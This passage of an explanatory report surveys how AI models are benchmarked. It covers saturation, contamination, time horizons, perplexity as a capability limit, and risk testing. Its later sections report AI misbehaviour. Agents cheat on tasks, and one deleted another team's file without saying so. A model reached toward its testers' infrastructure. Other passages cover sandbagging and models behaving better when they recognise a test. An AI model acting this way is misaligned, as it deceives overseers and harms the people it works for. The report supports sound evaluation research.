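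The study also tested some common beliefs about how to keep a benchmark useful. Age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the study analysed all the factors together. The simple trend with age was weak. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for the same gap. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, but open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice.

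Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation. Their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, which is far too few to rule out a benefit. The conclusion is still plausible, because models can get better at the subject even when secrecy stops them from memorising the answers.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful. The company with the tutoring app may only need to know that a model handles school algebra reliably, so a dozen models scoring 98% is good news. Someone who wants to rank those models, or find one that is better than the rest, needs harder questions. A suite for both readers should include easy and hard questions, a statement of which claim each test supports, and a rule for retiring a test that no longer supports its claim.

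### Checking whether the model has seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because people post benchmark questions in papers, code repositories and forums, and developers then collect web text for training.

Developers are in the best position to check for overlap between a test and their training data, because they can search the data for long strings of words from the test. Such a search will miss paraphrases and translations, but it would be a good start. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed this overlap. Test designers can help by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes copies of the test easy to find and filter out.

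Outsiders can test for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. Other researchers did this for GSM8K and found that performance dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues regard as a likely sign of contamination. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones. If a model scores 92% on the old set and 84% on the new one while people score 90% on both, the best explanation for the model's drop is familiarity with the old questions. If people also score 8 points lower on the new set, the new questions are harder.

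A held-out test set, whose items the designers keep from developers, protects better than any search. Bean and colleagues recommend one for every benchmark, but they also describe a slower problem that it doesn't entirely solve. Developers try many techniques on a popular benchmark and keep those that raise the score. After a few years, the models suit the benchmark unusually well, even if nobody has trained on its questions.

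A benchmark can also have both contamination and mistakes in the test itself. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether models had trained on the software projects used in the benchmark. The first flaw lowers scores and the second raises them, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for both. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

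### Setting a human baseline

A score of 70% means little to someone who doesn't know what people score, yet only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline. The people tested should resemble those in the claim. An average adult hasn't studied international law, so outscoring one on a law exam is not much of an achievement. A claim that a model knows more chemistry than a novice could easily find out should be tested against novices with a search engine and a realistic amount of time, and a claim about replacing a chemist's judgement should be tested against chemists.

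METR has built a scale from human baselines. It pays programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to models. From the results, METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

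Time horizons are appealing because most readers have a better feel for three hours of work than for 70% on an exam. But human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a linear relationship between the two. Tasks hardly got harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but they did get harder above that. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

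### Putting different tests on one scale

Because benchmarks saturate, a suite that lasts for years has to replace its tests, and then the old and new scores don't match. A model that scores 40% on a new test may be far better than one that scored 85% on the old one. Item response theory, which exam boards have used for decades, offers a way round this. It treats a score as the result of the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones:

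P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability *C* equals difficulty *D*, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With slope *a* = 1 and *D* = 0, raising *C* from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 50% to 73%, but the same improvement from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 95% to 98%. So progress on a nearly saturated benchmark looks slow even when models are improving at a steady rate.

The formula can also compare models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark with *a* = 1 and *D* = 0, so its capability is 1. A second model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It also scores 50% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. If a new model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, its capability is 3, two units above the old model's. In practice, a computer estimates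 all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 (Epoch AI, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

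A shared suite could use the same method. No developer would need to run every benchmark, and the suite's owners could replace tests without losing the historical record, as long as enough models were tested on both the old and the new ones. The scores can still be quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers about five months of progress.

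The method is weakest near the top of a test. The formula gives a rise from 95% to 98% the same weight as a rise from 50% to 73%, so a few faulty questions can badly distort the estimate. The basic formula also lets scores range from 0% to 100%, while MMLU's effective range is from 25%, which a model gets by guessing, to about 93%. Epoch has corrected for this in a similar index by rescaling scores so that the guessing rate becomes 0% and the ceiling becomes 100%. That correction would turn an MMLU score of 90% into about 96%.

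Summarizing a model's capabilities in a single number also assumes that they reflect a single ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that when researchers extract one general factor from benchmark scores, that factor is often a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, which obscures the differences between abilities. Kearns's own method accounts for size before looking for separate abilities, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. However, it requires the size of each model, which developers of closed models usually don't disclose.

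A single index can hide differences in progress between kinds of task. Epoch examined four measures in April 2026. Three, including the Capabilities Index, showed that progress had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such change. Epoch warns that the first three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models directly on the tasks because a computer can check the answers. An index made mostly from such tests is a poor guide to how well a model advises a patient or edits a contract. A model report should therefore give the scores behind the index as well as the index itself.

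### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon estimates became less reliable in early 2026. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the collection had few very long tasks, and that METR had more often guessed than measured how long those tasks take humans.

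Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to do one.

The full title of the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR published its response in November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.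 When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These open-ended tasks are closer to real research, where it's often unclear what needs doing or whether someone has done it well, but they are harder to standardise. A program can check whether code runs, but only a person can decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and METR's researchers may judge it differently than another group would. If a shared suite included such tasks, it would need several independent judges and a published measure of how often they agreed. Otherwise two developers' scores on the same task could differ only because one had stricter graders.

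The lack of hard tasks is a particular problem for safety claims. Companies often justify a release by arguing that the model falls short of some dangerous level of ability, but this argument requires a relevant test that the model still fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet, whose answers cannot be in the training data. This suits mathematics, where people or computers can check a proof, much better than biology, where checking an answer could take months in a laboratory. Models with a very wide range of abilities could also fail to solve a famous open problem, so the upper limit it sets may be far too high to be reassuring.

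### OpenAI's proposal for a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, a measure that needs no exam questions, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To test it, researchers take text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign. The outcome is the log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss:

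loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N* tokens, and perplexity = exp(loss)

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty among four equally likely options. Lower values of both measures are better.

OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This increase is more significant than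 it looks, because much of the code is easy to predict and the remaining gains have to come from the difficult parts.

Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. Every new piece of text gives testers thousands of predictions to score, so they don't have to write questions or pay experts. It also picks up improvements early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the 13 values that OpenAI released and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could not have seen this acceleration in scores on a saturated exam.

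Pachocki wanted the number to inform people and also to serve as a basis for common limits. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), The Rupture Brief quotes Pachocki as saying in an interview that "we must establish a stopping point".

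Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed OpenAI's perplexity data but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that differences in training data and in how models split up text make the numbers hard to compare. OpenAI's chart showed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although nobody who had used both would have called them equally capable. Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic to publish its figures or explain what was wrong with the measure.

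### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but argued against using it alone as the basis for a limit.

Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A loss of 0.80 at Anthropic might represent a better or worse model than a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI.

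Kaplan's main argument is that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs, can make a model much better at solving problems without changing the pretrained model's loss. To show this, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) both give the figures.

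| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points. On Epoch's trend, that would be about eleven months of progress, assuming the two versions of the index have similar units (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model (last row).

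Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Under a limit, developers gain by making a model look worse than it is, rather than better as with most benchmarks, and a held-out test set doesn't prevent this. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher, gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable.

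Even if a limit is applied honestly, developers who can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Kaplan would prefer to combine a capability index for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers.

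The paired figures show that loss can't stand in for the capability of a finished model, and a model report that gave only the loss would leave out most of what changed between GPT-4o and o3. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's actual proposal, because by Kaplan's own account it involved limits based on loss "and other measurements". Anthropic's alternative also has a weakness that Kaplan found in OpenAI's. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index mixes public benchmarks with internal ones, so outsiders can't reproduce it, just as they can't test a model on OpenAI's private code.

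Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov compared each model's score on the Epoch index with the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So a limit that froze perplexity would have roughly halved the rate of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and a real limit would change developers' behaviour in a way that past data can't capture.

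### What a comparable version would need

Ivanov's study also shows that comparable perplexity figures are technically feasible. It tested every model on the same text, all of it newer than any of the models' training data, which rules out contamination. The text included ordinary web pages, miscellaneous material and code, and the type of text hardly affected the result. This partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's curve fell because its recent models had trained on more code.

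Ivanov also adjusted for the way each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, each assigning it a total log probability of −200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. The second model looks much worse, although both have a loss of 0.20 per character. A shared standard should therefore report loss per character or byte, because those counts do not depend on how a model splits text.

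Access is harder to arrange. Ivanov could download the models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the pretrained versions of their best ones. An independent body could write a new test file, publish a digital fingerprint of it, and then have its own evaluators run it inside each company on the same day. It could release the file afterwards so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint and look for oddities in the text. The evaluators would also have to confirm that the pretrained model they tested was the one behind the product, and that nobody had deliberately weakened it.

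The companies would then have a comparable number for pretraining. To compare the finished models, the same evaluators would need to run a common set of capability tests, update it as models improved, and place the results on a public scale such as Epoch's. A model report could print the two numbers side by side. If OpenAI's reports had done this for GPT-4o and o1, readers would have seen that o1 was far more capable and that the improvement came after pretraining.

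## Measuring risks

A capability score describes what a model can do when a tester asks. Risk also depends on who else uses the model, what they want, whether the released product helps them, and how bad the result would be. Readers who learned that o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o could not have known from that alone how much more dangerous it was.

### From a capability to a harm

To measure the risk of scam messages, a developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and by what steps. In this example, a criminal who writes poor English uses a foundation model to write to strangers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, explains that companies usually work with specialists to find the "bottlenecks", the steps that currently stop people from causing severe harm. The criminal's bottleneck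 is fluent writing, so the developer tests how well the model writes messages that people believe. The developer also sets a threshold before testing, such as messages as convincing as a professional fraudster's.

If the model crosses that threshold, the developer knows that the threat is possible but not how large it is. Suppose criminals request a million messages a month and safeguards block 95% of them, so 50,000 get through. If the model's help raises the share of these messages that succeed from 0.10% to 0.15%, there are 25 extra victims a month. At $2,000 each, the extra loss is $50,000 a month.

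extra harm = attempts × share that get through × increase in success rate × loss per success

The capability test helps estimate only the increase in the success rate. If the safeguards blocked 80% of requests instead of 95%, the loss would quadruple to $200,000 with no change in the test score. If criminals could get equally good messages from a free model elsewhere, the extra harm would be close to zero, however well the model scored.

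For a biological attack, nobody has good numbers for most of these factors. Developers' safety frameworks reduce the need for these numbers by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. A developer has less need to estimate attempts and severity if its model clearly lacks those capabilities, but the missing numbers become very important if the model has or might have them.

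### What each kind of test can support

Knowledge tests are the easiest way to gather evidence. The Forum's examples include WMDP, which tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research. These tests work best for initial screening. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release, testers can usually stop there.

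A low score can mislead if the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging), so testers have to find out why the score was low. Comparisons with earlier models can also mislead. If a developer approves each model because it is only slightly better than the last, ten small improvements can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference would avoid this.

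Task simulations require a model to do more than answer questions. In a typical cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. This is fairly close to a real attack, which also takes place on computers, though a real target may have staff who notice and respond. Simulations are less convincing in biology, where a model can write a correct plan that a beginner can't carry out.

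Uplift studies compare how people perform with and without a model. They provide the most direct evidence of how much the model helps, but they are slow and expensive.

Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave when it could behave otherwise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Any competent agent can delete a file, so it is more useful to measure how often it deletes the wrong one. That rate depends heavily on the scenarios testers choose, so a result from one set of scenarios is not a general rate of misbehaviour.

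### An uplift study in a laboratory

In February 2026 the research organisation Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a preregistered randomised trial with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models.

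Of the 77 people with the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success in either group would have raised that group's rate by about 1.3 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the models nearly doubling the success rate.

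The individual tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. The group with the models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that model access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

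Whether this is reassuring depends on the threshold. A developer whose threshold was a fivefold increase could cite the study as good evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of it, but one whose threshold was a doubling could not, because the interval includes 2. The study also does not cover the models of December 2026. Because such trials take months to run and analyse, they will nearly always describe models that newer ones have overtaken.

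Developers could recruit fewer people by sharing trials. If three developers each ran a trial with two groups of 76, they would need 456 people in total. One joint trial with a group for each model and a single comparison group would need 304. The three models' results would also be comparable, because the same organisers would randomly assign people from the same pool to each model.

### AILuminate, an attempt at a common suite

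AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, is the closest thing to an agreed set of risk tests. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the working group that developed and maintains the benchmark included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, civil society representatives, and technical experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts and counts the responses that break its rules in 12 hazard categories.

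| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice; sexual content |

The MLCommons benchmark has 24,000 prompts. Developers can practice on half of them to find and fix problems, while MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. A model that does much better on the practice half than on the hidden half has probably learned the practice prompts.

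People can't read 12,000 responses from every model, so a program grades them. MLCommons built this grader by combining several openly available safety models and fine-tuning them. The grader's accuracy matters most for the safest models. If a model breaks the rules in 12 of its 12,000 responses (0.1%) and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones, the grader will report about 120 false violations along with the real ones. The model's measured violation rate will then be about 1.1%.

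MLCommons grades models from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires fewer than 0.1% violations. The other grades depend on how a model compares with a reference made from two of the safest small open-weight models. A model earns Very Good if it has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, Good if it has between half and one and a half times as many, Fair if it has up to three times as many, and Poor if it has more than that.

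A relative scale is easy to explain to a buyer, but a model's grade can change when the reference does. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of responses, a model that breaks them in 1.8% is graded Good. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference that breaks them in 1%, the same responses are graded Fair. A model report that quotes an AILuminate grade should also give the benchmark version and the percentage of responses that broke the rules.

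MLCommons worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation to add French in version 1.1, released in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons has since started work on agents and on models that handle images. It also released version 0.5 of a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and planned version 1.0 for early 2026. It warned that grading errors made version 0.5 unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

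AILuminate's main chat test covers only single exchanges, so it can't detect a model that gives in after twenty minutes of persuasion. It also excludes bias, which MLCommons says requires longer context or repeated interactions. Most importantly, it judges whether a response is acceptable, not how much the response would help someone cause harm. In the weapons category, a weak model that offers useless instructions fails, while a very capable model that refuses passes. AILuminate can therefore support a claim that a chatbot rarely produces harmful text in response to ordinary requests, but not a claim that a model adds little to the danger of a biological attack.

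### Safety scores that track capability

A benchmark labeled "safety" can still mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested how common this was. They collected dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and used the single factor that explained most of the variation to give each model a general capability score. They then calculated that score's correlation with results on various safety benchmarks.

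Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with general capability. The correlation was about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could improve on both just by training a bigger model, and then present the gain as progress on safety. Tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks had much lower correlations, so this problem doesn't apply to every safety test.

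Whether a test should correlate with general capability depends on how it is used. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities when comparing models' potential for harm. That is sensible, because more knowledgeable models should score higher on a test of dangerous knowledge. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer claims that a more capable model is safer because it scores higher. The owners of a shared suite could publish each test's correlation with general capability and update it as new models arrive.

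Newer results suggest that some risks vary separately. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on that test, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If both tests mainly measured general capability, they should have ranked the companies in a similar order.

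### What a cheating rate means

The differences in Gray Swan's cheating test are very large.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
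| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and testers repeated each variant five times. With so few scenarios, the uncertainty is wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so different scenarios could easily change its rank relative to close neighbours in the table. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. It is harder to know whether the same gap would appear in a customer's own work, because the customer's tasks may offer quite different temptations.

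Other cheating studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When not told to avoid cheating, models passed 41.5% of attempts, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes. An earlier NIST check found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

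The denominator accounts for part of the difference. Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, passes with cheating come to about 15% (41.5% minus 26.1%), still about 50 times NIST's figure. The rest must come from differences in the models, tasks, internet access and definitions of cheating. A shared suite has to fix all of these to report a cheating rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the program that looks for cheating may miss some of it. In one case, the institute gave a model a cybersecurity task that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Cheating of this kind shows how the model behaves and also distorts its capability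 score, so testers should report both the rate of success without cheating and the rate of cheating.

Because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are fair. The company pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear on the tracker. According to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's version of a TechCrunch report, the tracker is meant to help developers establish common safety standards. Someone without commercial ties to the developers would need to inspect the hidden items before the tracker could do that.

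### Models that recognise tests

Propensity tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is getting weaker. In UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

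The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model raises the same suspicion in real tasks. If it does so in nearly all of them, it can't tell tests from real use very well. A rate of 2% in real tasks would mean that it can distinguish the two, and it could then behave well only when it is being scored.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. In the institute's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

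There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in a situation that tempted them to take a shortcut, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

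The same experiment casts some doubt on tests with obvious traps. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on peralice's unfinished benchmark, but it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A developer that reported only the trap results would give readers too favourable an impression of the model.

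Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported related results in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Models' covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Researchers who can change that awareness can at least estimate how much it distorts a score. Apollo Research (2026) treats growing test awareness as a threat to preparedness in its own right, and discusses giving evaluators deeper access to a model's internals as one response. Outside testers who can only send prompts can't run the kind of experiment Hobbhahn reported, but they can repeat peralice's experiment and publish the rates with and without the extra line.

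### Realistic settings and actual use

Another response is to make tests look more like real work. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method that starts from past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. Mentions of being tested were far less common in model outputs than in conventional evaluations. The method suits chat better than agents, because an agent's next action may delete a file or send an email, and testers then have to simulate everything that follows. Most outside evaluators also lack such conversations, so the developer would have to run the test or share sensitive data.

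Incidents from actual use avoid the realism problem. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* has gathered 3,607 public reports, mostly from users, of agents misbehaving. An AI model sorted the reports by type and severity. It rated 40.7% as negligible and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't be used to calculate how often problems occur because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A popular model will also attract more complaints than an obscure one. The reports are useful for showing testers what to test. The most common category was "overeagerness", with 1,566 reports, compared with 217 for reward hacking, a kind of cheating that researchers have studied heavily. This may partly reflect what users notice, since a deleted folder is more obvious than a cleverly faked test result.

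METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection but covers each case in more detail. In 25 incidents, the agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in 5 it took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is useful for a safety argument because it suggests what kind of protection was still sufficient. But 18 of the incidents came from METR's own capability evaluations, so not all of the evidence comes from actual use.

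A developer could connect the two types of evidence by reporting how many tasks its agents performed, how many its monitors checked and how many serious incidents those monitors found. If serious incidents were much more frequent in use than in a shared test, the test's maintainers would know that it needed replacing.

### How broad the suite should be

People can disagree about which risks to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, favours a broad approach. For *Under the radar?* (2024), it reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society. It argues that evaluations should also cover how people use a product, including whether they rely on it too much, and effects on jobs and energy use. It also wants the people affected to help design the tests, because current evaluations seem to serve corporate needs or academic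 curiosity more than the public.

The case for a narrow suite is that specialists and money are scarce, and some harms, such as a pandemic, cannot be undone, whereas a company can correct a biased product after release. Governments may also find it easier to agree on tests for weapons than on what counts as fair treatment, which varies with the country and the product.

However, supporters of narrow suites don't agree on what belongs in them.

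| Source | Severe risks it covers |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Frontier Model Forum | The same weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous AI research, with some developers adding deception |
| Gray Swan | Chemical; biological; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on severe risks, has five headings: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It has no heading for weapons. Gray Swan lists security among its "general" risks, alongside bias, data protection, harmful content and human–AI interaction. Limiting a standard to catastrophic risk would therefore still leave room for disagreement about which risks it covers.

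A narrow suite would also miss harms that are individually small but very common. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1% of ten million applicants because of their names, it harms 100,000 people, but California's law would not count this as a catastrophe. A company choosing a model for that tool needs the bias result far more than the biology result.

Tests of a model can measure only some of these risks. For bias, testers can submit the same job application under different names and compare the outcomes, though a hospital or a bank would need different examples. For privacy, they can check whether a model reveals personal details from its training data, but they need company records to learn what happens to users' conversations. No set of prompts can measure effects on employment, because these depend on thousands of employers' decisions over several years. Those effects belong in usage reports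 and labour statistics.

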